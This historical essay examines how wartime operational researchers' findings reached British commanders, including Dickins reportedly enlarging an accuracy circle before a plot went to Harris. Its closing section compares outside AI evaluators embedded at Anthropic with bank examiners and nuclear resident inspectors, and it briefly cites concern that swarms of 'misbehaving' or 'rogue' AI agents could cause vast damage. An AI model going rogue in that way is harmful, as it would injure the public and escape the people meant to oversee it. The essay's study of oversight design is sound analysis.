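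Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, called the plan "unduly optimistic" and expected the Germans to develop a new receiver "very easily". U-boats did not get one until October 1943, but Cherwell had reason to doubt the forecast number of attacks. In late March 1943, Coastal Command tried an intensive patrol called Operation Enclose, using 115 aircraft, only some of which had the new radar. They made 15 attacks on 41 boats, or 0.37 per boat. This was nearly five times the earlier rate, but at the same rate per aircraft, a force of 260 would have made only about 0.8 attacks per boat, less than half the forecast.

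The decision was up to the Anti-U-boat Committee, which Churchill chaired. The committee had already seen a similar calculation in a paper for its 5 February meeting, which estimated that one Liberator, a long-range bomber, would save about 16 ships by protecting convoys: 13 through its presence and three through the U-boats it sank. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) reports that politics stalled the paper and that critics disparaged it as "slide rule strategy". Blackett complained of Whitehall's "allergy to arithmetic", but the naval and air staffs took in the result and asked again for more aircraft.

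*Closing the Mid-Atlantic Air Gap* describes a wider quarrel over long-range aircraft that set Coastal Command and the Admiralty against the Air Ministry, Bomber Command and Churchill. The Bay plans divided even Coastal Command and the Admiralty. John Slessor, Coastal Command's new head, wanted to concentrate on protecting threatened convoys and send whatever aircraft remained to the Bay.

At the committee's meeting on 31 March, Arthur Harris argued that giving up 190 bombers would stop his attacks on Germany for four months. Charles Portal, Chief of the Air Staff, did not want to move bombers on the basis of "a theoretical calculation". Churchill accepted that sinking even three or four U-boats a month in the Bay would be valuable, but he would not take aircraft from the convoys or from Bomber Command. He told the Admiralty and the Air Ministry to work out what they might ask the Americans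 for. In this account, from Weapons and Warfare, Churchill made the final decision, while the Air Ministry's history credits Slessor with deciding to strengthen the patrols without weakening either of the other campaigns.

Slessor was still angry 13 years later. He had received the Admiralty's paper only the day before the committee was to discuss it, and he complained that the Admiralty had not first consulted "the man most directly concerned, namely myself". He called the plan "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind". He replied to the committee on 4 April, arguing that leadership, morale, courage and skill mattered most in battle and that no formula could capture them.

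Part of this objection was sound, because the plans depended on what the Germans would do. On 27 April the German command ordered U-boats to stay underwater at night and fight aircraft on the surface by day. Neither Raushenbush nor Williams had foreseen this order, which caused most of the summer's sinkings, but it was itself a response to the night attacks. Raushenbush's forecast of 25 sinkings a month was also not far out. Aircraft sank 28 boats between May and early August, or about nine a month, with roughly half the planned force. Morse and Kimball would have considered a forecast within a factor of three close.

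Slessor's argument about human factors is weaker, because it would count against any calculation, including those in his own paper on protecting convoys. Within weeks he had reversed his position, though the surviving record does not show why. He drafted a telegram asking Washington for 72 more aircraft for the Bay. Washington refused on 1 May, because the spare aircraft it had predicted did not exist. Near the end of May, Slessor told the committee that events had confirmed the American plan's figures. Significant American reinforcements arrived only in October, when the offensive was over.

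Slessor had no such quarrel with the scientists over tactics. In the spring of 1943 his crews were following detailed guidance on how high to fly, how often to relieve lookouts and where to aim, much of it based on his section's research. After the war he called operational research "absolutely essential" to a modern air force, and wrote that the scientific approach could be as valuable in tactics as in technical matters. He added that strategy by slide rule could usefully supplement a commander's experience but never replace it.

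Slessor's distinction between tactics and strategy is reasonable, but it probably doesn't fully explain his behaviour in 1943. He could try a new search height on his own authority and drop it if it failed. The Bay plan came from another service, committed his command to results someone else had forecast, and needed aircraft he did not control.

### Conditions for acceptance

The cases differ most clearly in whether the person receiving the advice had the power to act on it. The Admiralty could enlarge convoys using the ships it already had. Slessor could order intensive patrols with his own aircraft, and did so even while arguing that the Bay deserved less effort. But he could not take bombers from Harris, and Churchill could not make the US Navy supply aircraft. Committee papers, minutes and telegrams from the time support this distinction, so it does not depend on memoirs.

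When the decision was made at a higher level, an officer had to take the advice there. Newall did this for Dowding's case, and his persistence on the second day mattered more than Dowding's appearance on the first. The Bay plan also had senior supporters, including the head of the Royal Navy and the American admiral in London. But they had bypassed Slessor, who would have to run the offensive, and his opposition gave the doubters an ally. An analyst's finding seems to need the support of the officer who will have to act on it, as well as someone of high rank. The minutes document Newall's part well, but Weapons and Warfare does not name an officer who played the same part in the convoy decision.

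Timing also helped, though less obviously. Heavy losses made the Admiralty willing to question an old rule, and the collapse in France strengthened Dowding's argument by the day. But Appleyard's paper appeared in the last year of the war, after the Navy had already returned to convoys. A crisis also makes resources scarcer. The danger that made the Bay offensive attractive was the reason nobody had aircraft to spare for it. A crisis is therefore a good time to propose a change, unless the change requires large resources. The dates are well documented, but their effect on people's thinking is an inference.

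There is weaker evidence that it helps to have a commander who asks for advice. Dowding asked for his figures, while Slessor had not asked for the Bay plan. But the Admiralty adopted Blackett's recommendation for larger convoys even though nobody seems to have asked him about their size. The account of Dowding's request in the Air Ministry's history probably came from the operational research section itself, so the evidence for this condition is largely participants' recollections.

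Small successes probably helped analysts earn a hearing for larger proposals, but commanders rarely recorded this trust as a reason for a decision at the time. According to the Air Ministry's history, the senior air staff officer at Fighter Command sent Larnder appreciative notes after successful interceptions, months before Dowding asked for the loss figures. HistoryNet attributes the US Navy's willingness to risk the Enigma secret to the analysts' earlier results. The strongest evidence that such trust had limits is Williams, who had done as much as anyone to make aircraft dangerous to U-boats but still did not get the 190 bombers he wanted.

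## Giving advice the commander does not want

The 190 bombers that Williams wanted belonged to Bomber Command, and Arthur Harris was convinced that its bombers could win the war on their own by bombing German cities. Between 1941 and 1945, analysts on the command's staff and outside it produced findings that its leaders disliked. Harris and his officers adopted some of these at once and fought others for years, and a few may never have reached them.

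### The Butt report

For the first two years of the war, Bomber Command judged its night raids largely by what crews said on their return. Reconnaissance photographs sometimes contradicted them. According to the Air Ministry's history, some oil plants that the command claimed to have put out of action were undamaged and working. In 1941 Lord Cherwell arranged a study of night photographs. D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, carried it out and reported that August.

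Butt examined 633 photographs taken by cameras on some of the bombers during night raids between 2 June and 25 July. He compared the ground in them with the target each crew was supposed to have attacked, and also read the operational summaries. He found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. On moonless nights it was one in fifteen.

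A circle with a radius of five miles covers 79 square miles, so many of the crews counted as successful had probably bombed open country. About a third of the aircraft sent out had not claimed to attack. About 22 per cent of the whole force, a third of the remaining two-thirds, therefore came within five miles, which is close to the one in five that Cox gives in *Reaping the Whirlwind*.

Sir Richard Peirse, who then led the command, noted on the report that such inaccurate bombing could not have caused the damage the raids were known to have done. Robert Saundby, his senior air staff officer, objected that the weather had been bad and that Butt had looked at only a tenth of the sorties. But with 633 photographs, chance would rarely shift a true figure of one in three by more than about four percentage points. Photographs from the same night share the same weather, which widens that margin,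 but not by enough to reconcile the result with the crews' claims.

Saundby's other objection was better. He suspected that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, which would have made the command look worse than it was. But Harris later said that the commanders had given the cameras to their best crews, and in that case the command's actual performance was worse than Butt's figures.

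Peirse should have been less surprised than anyone, because in October 1940 he had told the Air Staff in a semi-official letter that only one aircraft in five found its target on long flights and one in three on short ones. Two months later, the Air Staff planned a campaign against 17 synthetic oil plants and assumed that half the aircraft would attack the right place. On that assumption, the campaign required 3,400 sorties. At Peirse's rate of one in five, it would have required 8,500.

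The command's leaders had a fair idea of the problem, but nobody on their staff had the job of measuring it. Basil Dickins, a scientist from the Ministry of Aircraft Production, had been reporting on the command's operations every month since August 1940, but he covered German night fighters and bomber losses. Butt had no bombing policy to defend. Cherwell also made a sensible argument for acting on Butt's results, which was that even if the figures were inaccurate, they were striking enough to show that navigation had to improve. Charles Portal thought the figures might be "wide of the mark" but agreed with Cherwell. That month Peirse asked for an operational research section of his own.

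### Cherwell's estimate and its critics

Butt's figures showed that the policy of bombing individual factories and railway yards at night was unworkable. The Air Staff concluded that it should choose larger targets and that the country needed more bombers.

In their plan of September 1941, evidence that the force bombed badly became part of the case for making it ten times larger. The plan covered 43 German towns with 15 million inhabitants. Each month the towns were to receive a ton of bombs for every 800 people, or 18,750 tons in total. This was roughly the rate that the Air Staff thought Coventry had suffered in one night. The planners assumed that a quarter of the aircraft would attack the target, so the force had to carry 75,000 tons, or 25,000 loads of three tons. A squadron of 16 aircraft could fly 100 sorties a month, so the plan needed 250 squadrons, or 4,000 bombers. In 1942 the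 command seldom had many more than 400 ready for operations.

Churchill told Portal that he did not place "unbounded confidence" in bombing, but he had no other way to strike at Germany and let it continue. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of the German population, especially industrial workers. Cox points out that Harris did not originate this policy, since he took over the command eight days later.

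Cherwell supported it in a minute to Churchill on 30 March. Studies of German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns had found that a ton of bombs on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would carry three tons on each of about 14 sorties before it was lost, or about 40 tons in all. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 people, Cherwell wrote, most of the inhabitants would lose their homes. He had little doubt that this would break the people's spirit.

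The multiplication is correct. Ten thousand bombers carrying 40 tons each would drop 400,000 tons, and half of that, at 100 to 200 people a ton, would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. The 58 towns had 22 million inhabitants. But the calculation assumes that the last ton dropped on a town makes as many people homeless as the first, although many of the later bombs would fall on ruins.

In *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, Tizard (1942) questioned Cherwell's inputs and doubted that the policy could be decisive before mid-1943. The official programme provided for 8,115 bombers after Coastal Command had taken its share, but factories usually delivered about 85 per cent of a programme, which left 7,000. If all 7,000 flew 14 sorties each and were lost, the command would end the period no stronger than it began, which Tizard thought absurd. He therefore halved Cherwell's total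 tonnage. He also halved the proportion of bombs likely to hit a town, because the new radio aid to navigation had a limited range and the Germans would probably jam it.

| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons dropped | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Share falling on built-up areas | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Tons on built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 |
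| Average damage, compared with Hull | Ten times | Three or four times |

Blackett, by then at the Admiralty, checked the estimate separately. C. P. Snow, a scientist and civil servant who made the quarrel famous in lectures in 1960, said that Cherwell's figure for destroyed houses was six times too high according to Blackett and five times too high according to Tizard. Tizard's own numbers imply that Cherwell overestimated the weight of bombs on target by a factor of four. These factors are fairly close, and by any of them Cherwell's estimate was far too high.

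Cherwell conceded the numbers but kept his conclusion. He told Tizard that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to save the Prime Minister from doing arithmetic. In *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, Cherwell (1942) maintained that even on Tizard's low figures the bombing would be catastrophic for Germany.

Tizard had not denied that the damage would be severe, but he argued that it might not be decisive, and that Britain could lose the war at sea while it waited to find out. He told the Air Minister, Archibald Sinclair, that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy, provided it was carried out with roughly the 4,000 bombers the Air Staff had asked for. This was a fair position, but a minister who wanted to go ahead could easily take it as support for building more bombers.

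Cherwell's estimate prevailed for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. He was much closer to Churchill than Tizard was, the policy was already in force, and the factories were tooling up for it. Sinclair and Portal called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing", but they listed conditions that had to be met, including the 50 per cent accuracy that Tizard disputed. Nobody could check the most important step in the argument, that destroying houses would break the will to fight. Kirby and Capey (1997), in *The area bombing of Germany in World War II*, conclude that misapplied operational research helped to validate the campaign.

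On 30 May 1942, as a demonstration, Harris sent a thousand bombers to Cologne, using training crews to make up the number. The raid destroyed 600 acres of the city. Cox writes that it was meant to influence Whitehall as much as to damage Cologne. In September Churchill ordered the command to expand to 50 squadrons.

### What Dickins's section studied

Bomber Command's operational research section had started work the previous September under Dickins. Its task was to increase the weight of bombs on the target for each aircraft lost. By 1944 it had 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants. One group studied the success of raids, another studied losses, and others dealt with radar, statistics, photographs and manpower.

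The section's analysis of navigators' logs from 1941 helps explain Butt's results. On 61 per cent of 178 sorties, the navigator never managed to fix the aircraft's position. The scientists then tested each new navigational aid and worked out how to use it. Their most valuable idea concerned Oboe, a system in which two ground stations tracked an aircraft by radar and signalled when it should release its bombs. A pair of stations could guide only one aircraft at a time, so Oboe seemed useful mainly against small targets such as battleships. Dickins proposed that a few Oboe aircraft should drop markers for all the others to aim at. By the section's own estimate, raids led this way in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as earlier raids led by specialist target-finding crews.

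The section also persuaded the command to send its bombers in a tight stream. A German ground controller could direct only one night fighter at a time, so bombers that crossed his area together gave him fewer chances to intercept them. Many officers feared collisions. Before the Cologne raid, Harris asked how many to expect with 1,000 aircraft an hour over the target. The scientists knew that earlier, thinner raids had produced no recorded collisions, and that the frequency should rise with the square of the number of aircraft per hour. They forecast at most one collision an hour, and the command lost one aircraft to a collision in the raid.

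The Air Ministry's history says that the section "did not attempt" studies of whether to attack one kind of target rather than another. A different group of scientists, R.E.8, estimated the damage to the German economy. That group belonged to the Ministry of Home Security until early 1944. The section's own postwar account, LMH Archive's *Operational Research in Bomber Command*, has 21 chapters on subjects from raid analysis and radar to punched-card machinery, but none on what the command should have bombed.

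This division was defensible, since R.E.8 had studied the effects of German raids on Britain. But the analysts with daily access to Harris could tell him only how many bombs had fallen near the aiming point, not what those bombs had achieved. Their measure, bombs on target per aircraft lost, did not account for the target's value.

### Dyson's charge

Freeman Dyson, later a physicist, was one of the section's youngest members and worked in its losses group. In his 1998 interview for Web of Stories, he called Dickins "a very spineless character" and said Dickins never did the section's real job of telling Harris what he was doing wrong. Dyson also thought the command deliberately kept out scientists of Blackett's stature.

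Dyson's examples come from his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), parts of which appear in 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*. The command believed that crews became safer with experience. The section had confirmed this early in the war, and everyone was pleased. When Dyson repeated the study with later data, he found that by 1944 experience no longer made any difference. He and his colleagues suspected that German fighters were using upward-firing guns to attack from below, where even an experienced crew would not see them. They later learned that they were right.

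At a typical loss rate of 4 per cent per operation, a crewman's chance of surviving a tour of 30 operations was 0.96³⁰, or 29 per cent. If skill did not improve those odds, the command needed another way to improve them. Dyson's group wanted to remove the bomber's two gun turrets, which would have reduced the crew from seven to five and, they hoped, made the aircraft 50 miles an hour faster. Dickins disapproved of the idea because, Dyson believed, Harris would not like it.

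Dyson's colleague Mike O'Loughlin was concerned about the escape hatches. About half the men in American bombers shot down by day escaped, compared with a quarter of those in the older British night bombers, the Halifax and the Stirling, and 15 per cent of those in the Lancaster. Darkness could explain why the British did worse than the Americans, but not why the Lancaster did worse than the Halifax. O'Loughlin blamed the Lancaster's hatch, which was 22 inches wide instead of 24. A man wearing a parachute had to get through it in the dark while the aircraft fell out of control. The command agreed to a larger hatch after he campaigned for two years.

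The two-inch difference may not explain the whole gap, since the aircraft differed in other ways. But if the Lancaster had matched the Halifax's survival rate, another 100 of every 1,000 men shot down in Lancasters would have lived. Dyson thinks the command could even have come close to the American rate. That is harder to believe, because he had accepted that daylight might explain much of the American advantage.

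In his most damaging story, a sergeant brought Dickins a plot of the bombs dropped on Frankfurt, with the usual circle drawn three miles from the aiming point. Dickins remarked that there were "awfully few bombs inside the circle" and told her to change it to five miles before the plot went to Harris. The larger circle has 2.8 times the area. According to the Air Ministry's history, three miles was the section's standard measure of accuracy, so the change would have made the raid look better than earlier ones for no good reason.

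Thirty-five years later, Dyson remembered seeing this happen, but he does not claim to have been in the room when Dickins talked to Harris. Working in the losses group, he would have known a good deal about which ideas Dickins rejected but much less about what Dickins told Harris.

### Wakelam's case from the files

The military historian Randall Wakelam used the headquarters files to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. His *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)* (2006) argues that Harris and his senior officers relied on the section for many important decisions. *bomber command strategy* (2017), on the historian Terry Copp's website, also says Harris relied on the section's analysis throughout the war.

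*Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* (Wakelam, 2011) quotes the notes that officers wrote to one another on the section's reports. The best example is a study of 12 attacks on Essen between March and June 1942, in which the scientists found that the attacks had failed partly because only the most determined crews pressed on through the defences. The officer in charge of operations replied that the command had "proved conclusively the inefficacy" of its methods. Harris ordered that the report go to the groups, which controlled the squadrons, and that they brief their crews from it before the next attack on Essen.

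In a January 1943 report, the scientists warned that even expert crews sometimes failed to find the target, and they wanted changes to the bomb aimer's compartment, selection and training. Harris asked Saundby to fix the technical faults, starting with better aids for the crews who marked targets. In February 1944 Dickins proposed an overhaul of tactics to reduce losses. Harris wrote "I agree" but added that most of it had already been in their minds.

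The command did not always follow advice it had accepted on paper. It issued the new tactics on 22 March. On 30 March it sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg without diversionary raids, on a route with a straight leg of about 250 miles past two German fighter beacons. It lost 95 of them, or 12 per cent. Wakelam thinks that following the scientists' recommendations might have saved many of the crews.

Dickins wrote after the war that the commander-in-chief always welcomed frank opinions, including unrequested ones. Dickins was not a neutral witness, but the Essen report shows that he sometimes passed on bad news, so Dyson's "never" is too strong.

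### Advice on method and advice on purpose

Dyson and Wakelam used different kinds of evidence. Headquarters files preserve the reports that Dickins sent up and the replies they received. If he talked a junior analyst out of an idea, or had a map redrawn, the files might not record it. A junior analyst would remember the ideas that were dropped, but might never see Harris's note approving someone else's.

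They can also both be right if Harris welcomed advice on how to bomb cities but not on whether to bomb them. All the reports Wakelam quotes from 1942 and 1943 take the campaign's purpose for granted and suggest how to pursue it better. Dyson's deepest objection was to the purpose. He wrote that by January 1944 the bomb patterns had convinced him that the attacks on Berlin could not have a decisive effect, yet the crews were still hearing that they were winning a decisive battle. He put the number of Germans killed by the command's bombing at about 400,000, and thought factories in the burnt cities were often working again within weeks.

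This explanation does not cover the gun turrets and escape hatches, which were matters of method. The section's measure of effectiveness helps explain the case of the hatch. It counted a downed bomber as one aircraft lost whether the crew lived or died. A wider hatch put no more bombs on the target and saved no aircraft, so an analyst could work hard on the official problem and never notice the hatch. The turrets are more puzzling, since a faster bomber without them might have improved both halves of the measure. But removing them meant changing an aircraft in mass production and telling crews that their gunners were of little use. A trial with one squadron, like Gordon's at Coastal Command, could have tested the idea.

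Harris also used the section's advice on method to defend his view of what the bombing was for. On 31 December 1943 he asked Saundby for a paper on how the command might support the invasion of France, and told him to emphasise that heavy bombers were generally ineffective against precise targets and that railways were "an entirely unprofitable target". In February he backed this up with the section's calculation that wrecking a 50-acre railway yard would take 110 sorties with Oboe, or well over 1,000 with H2S, a radar set that aircraft could use beyond Oboe's range.

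The calculations seem to have been honest and, if anything, optimistic. In early attacks on 11 French and Belgian yards, the command sent 1.72 times the weight of bombs the section had thought necessary, and four yards still needed another attack. Wakelam takes this as support for Harris's doubts. But 1.72 times 110 sorties is only about 190, and the command could send nearly 800 aircraft to Nuremberg in a night. The section's figures supported Harris about distant targets but weakened his case about those within Oboe's range. The Air Ministry's history describes the attacks on French and Belgian railways as highly successful.

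### Turning the bombers to other targets

The bombers did attack those railways, because the commanders planning the invasion wanted them to. Their scientific adviser was Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had studied the effects of bombing in the Mediterranean. He worked for Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who led the invasion's air forces, and he could challenge Harris's arguments without Harris's approval.

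Kirby and Capey find that Bomber Command's resources were twice diverted from area attack to precise targets, once for the war against the U-boats and once for the invasion, and that the views of civilian analysts were decisive both times. They also question how independent and effective the command's own operational research section could be, given Harris's entrenched views.

The invasion fits their finding better than the U-boat war does. Blackett and Williams helped make the case for using heavy bombers at sea, but Williams never got the 190 he wanted. Bomber Command had given up six squadrons to Coastal Command in 1942, when the Admiralty was pressing for them and many ships were being sunk. The scientists' influence is hard to separate from the admirals'. In both cases, though, the analysts who argued for diverting bombers worked for someone who wanted them, and the decision was not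 up to Harris.

### Safeguards and their cost in trust

The other analysts could reach Harris only through Dickins, so they had no other way to give Harris a finding that Dickins disliked. This is a mild form of capture, in which an adviser drifts towards the views of the organisation being studied. It could happen without any threat from Harris, because Dickins only had to guess what Harris would want.

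A second reporting line would have let analysts take such findings to someone other than the commander. The episode that best shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a line involved an RAF officer rather than a scientist. In March 1942 Group Captain Sydney Bufton, of the Air Ministry's bomber operations directorate, proposed gathering the best crews into a special force to find and mark targets. Harris refused because he thought this would strip his other squadrons of their leaders. Without telling Harris, Bufton then sent a questionnaire to selected squadron commanders, won Portal's support and got his way. The Pathfinder Force began operations that August.

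Cox judges that Harris was wrong about the need for the force but had a point about the other squadrons. The new force brought no noticeable improvement until 1943, when it had better equipment. Harris was furious, with some reason, because an Air Ministry officer had gone to his subordinates behind his back. Analysts who did the same could expect to lose access to records and crews. A second reporting line would probably do less harm if the commander agreed to it at the start, saw each finding first and knew which kinds would be passed on, though he would still have some reason to show the analysts less.

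A right to publish inside the organisation is less provocative. Harris let the Essen report go to all his groups, but that was his choice. Under a standing right, Dyson could have circulated his study of experienced crews under his own name, with Dickins's objections attached. Other analysts could then have checked it, and Harris would have known about the disagreement. But some findings are painful to the people they concern. The command kept the escape rates and the odds of surviving a tour secret from the squadrons, presumably in part because it feared for morale. A commander who expects every draft to circulate may also stop asking dangerous questions, or ask for the answers in conversation.

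Fixing the measures in advance would have taken very little effort. If the section had published a rule that every plot must show the three-mile circle, Dickins could not have quietly enlarged it, and nobody would have had to accuse him. But fixing a measure in advance does not prevent choosing the wrong one, as the hatches show.

An outside reviewer can address questions that inside analysts avoid, provided the evidence can answer them. In April 1942, while the Admiralty and the Air Staff still disagreed over the bombers, the government asked a judge, John Singleton, what results Britain could expect from bombing Germany for six, 12 and 18 months. He was independent and heard both sides. But he could not establish how much the German raids had harmed British production or morale, so he had no baseline for estimating the effects of future raids. His report in May was so vague that the head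 of the Navy quoted it to support moving aircraft to the war at sea, while Portal dismissed it because it reached no conclusions.

Butt had the easier task of working out where the aircraft were when they took their photographs. He also worked from the photographs themselves rather than the command's summary of them. His report offended Peirse's officers, who spent the following weeks finding fault with it. A commander who expects a review like this has a reason to hand over less raw material, so the reviewer's right to see that material has to come from someone the commander must obey.

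## Telling an adviser from an inspector

The main obstacle to copying the wartime arrangement is that an outside safety researcher embedded in an AI company may have to tell the public that the company is taking too much risk. The wartime analysts shared their commanders' goal and kept their findings secret. If Basil Dickins softened his findings for Arthur Harris, as Freeman Dyson believed, he served his commander badly, but he had no duty to tell anyone outside the RAF.

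Companies have reasons to avoid accidents. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Global Security Mag that AI models going rogue are a business risk for the companies that build them. But a company doesn't bear the whole cost of an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it for three more months. The early release carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage, of which the company could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company's expected share is $0.5 billion. An adviser who wants what the company wants would recommend the early release, and an inspector acting for the public would object.

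In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that each leading developer take in a team of outside evaluators who would verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training methods are sound. Verifying commitments and reporting incidents are an inspector's tasks, but an adviser could also help with the assessments, so the proposal combines the two roles.

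### Examiners inside large banks

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access its own risk assessors have. The company compared them to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

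The most obvious difference is legal power. US law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and it makes corruptly obstructing an examination a crime. Examiners can send a bank a confidential warning about a problem, and if the bank doesn't fix it, the regulator can take enforcement action. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) calls the comparison of METR with bank regulators a "malicious lie", partly because Anthropic could remove METR's staff if it disliked what they did.

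Staffing is another difference. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the banking comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of rotating resident examiners, and regulators have decades of experience examining them. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's internal documents.

But legal powers and larger teams did not make the bank examiners tough. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study how it supervised banks. By his own account (Beim 2014), Beim had already done one study of bank examinations for the New York Fed. His report, which was confidential at first, said that a number of people believed supervisors had "paid excessive deference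 to banks" and so had been slower to look for problems and follow them up.

According to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which Common Dreams (2014) and PropertyCasualty360 (2014) republished, Beim found that managers watered down findings through consensus decisions and layers of vetting, and that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim told ProPublica that senior officers at the New York Fed had asked him to remove the remark. He refused, according to the article.

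Examiners can be captured, or drift towards the views of the organisation they examine, without being bribed. Bloomberg News reports Beim's finding that examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed that "a non-confrontational style" helped. The wartime analysts believed the same, with good reason, because they had no power and could learn nothing without the officers' cooperation. The examiners could demand documents, but they still needed bankers to explain them, and people are more willing to explain things to someone pleasant.

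Beim relied on what staff said about their own institution. Their accounts are good evidence of how deference arose, but not of how often examiners missed something that tougher ones would have caught. The report is more credible because the New York Fed commissioned it and had no obvious reason to want an unflattering result. The remark about three weeks is one person's impression, and capture might have been slower elsewhere.

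Carmen Segarra's case is more disputed. She joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked on its team at Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the Fed dismissed her after seven months. According to CU Times (2014), Segarra said she had lost her job for following Beim's recommendations when the Fed itself did not. The journalists who published her secret recordings of meetings argued that the recordings supported her view that the Fed's culture had not changed. The New York Fed strongly denied this. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaking was not a law or regulation, so the court did not decide whether she was right about the bank's policy.

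The recordings are still stronger evidence than one former employee's memory would be, because others could hear how supervisors spoke. But Segarra chose when to record, and her recordings covered only one team at one bank. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing that November. The opening remarks in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570* noted that Congress had given the Federal Reserve a great deal of power four years earlier, yet reports suggested that the New York Fed was back to business as usual. The added powers could not help much if supervisors were reluctant to use those they already had.

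Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began moving its resident examiners out of the banks' offices. During President Trump's first term, its head, Joseph Otting, abandoned the effort as "not practical", according to Zacks' *OCC Stops Removal of In-House Examiners*. Working among bankers probably does make examiners friendlier to them, but examiners who leave the building see less, just as Fighter Command's analysts lost touch with the staff when they moved a few miles from headquarters.

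The OCC has since announced a reorganisation under which the head of a separate unit for the largest banks reports directly to the Comptroller (OCC, 2025). This could leave fewer managers able to soften a finding, but it also gives the Comptroller's own views more influence. In February 2026 the current Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, told bank chiefs that the agency was reviewing its outstanding warnings to focus on material financial harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

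Dropping trivial warnings may help banks take the serious ones seriously, but it may also discourage examiners from raising a problem before it has cost anyone money. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight that is needed as AI increases cyber risks. Examiners still have the same legal access as before, but what they can usefully do with it depends on their superiors.

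### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators have also kept inspectors permanently on site, with stricter rules about how they live and much more openness about what they find. The Atomic Energy Commission began a trial in June 1974. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), assigned 20 inspectors to plants in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident the next year sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

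Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC had about 150 in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. A plant typically employs several hundred people, so two is a small team, and six evaluators in an AI company may not be as hopeless as Krell's criticism suggests. But the residents have help from specialists at the NRC's regional offices and headquarters, who cover subjects such as security and emergency planning. The residents also check the plant against detailed federal safety requirements, using an inspection programme that headquarters wrote. AI evaluators have to work out for themselves much of what to check.

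The federal rule on access, reproduced by FindLaw, closely resembles what Anthropic offered METR. It requires a plant to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules. The plant must also provide office space that the NRC approves, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment. METR's team, by contrast, uses hardware that Anthropic supplied. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to, so control room staff may not know that one is coming.

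Residents read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed earlier problems. They do some of this work at night or at weekends. Employees can also bring them safety allegations. When residents find something significant, they promptly tell the plant's operators so that the operators can correct it. They also tell NRC management, which considers whether to take enforcement action. A plant manager therefore can't keep the problem within the plant, whereas an RAF commander could keep a mistake within his command.

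The public also sees much of what residents find. Residents write up their inspections in quarterly reports, and the NRC posts each plant's findings on its website and holds public meetings about plants' performance. If a resident were too lenient with a plant, critics could compare those reports with whatever went wrong later.

Several rules deal with capture. Residents can spend no more than seven years at one plant. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. They also inspect other sites, in the NRC's words, "to enhance objectivity". Someone who has seen only one plant may come to think its bad practices are normal. Morse's group in Washington gained a similar advantage by comparing reports from different naval commands.

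Moving people means losing some expertise. A staff paper from the NRC (1997) found that residents had less experience on average than in the past. The share leaving the programme had risen in each of the previous four years, and the NRC could not train replacements fast enough. The commissioners asked their staff to weigh objectivity against expertise in deciding how long assignments should last. Harris had argued for expertise when he complained about scientists on short attachments. A seven-year limit gives a resident far longer to learn a plant than Morse's six-month postings gave an analyst. But if capture can begin within three weeks, the limit can't be the main protection against it.

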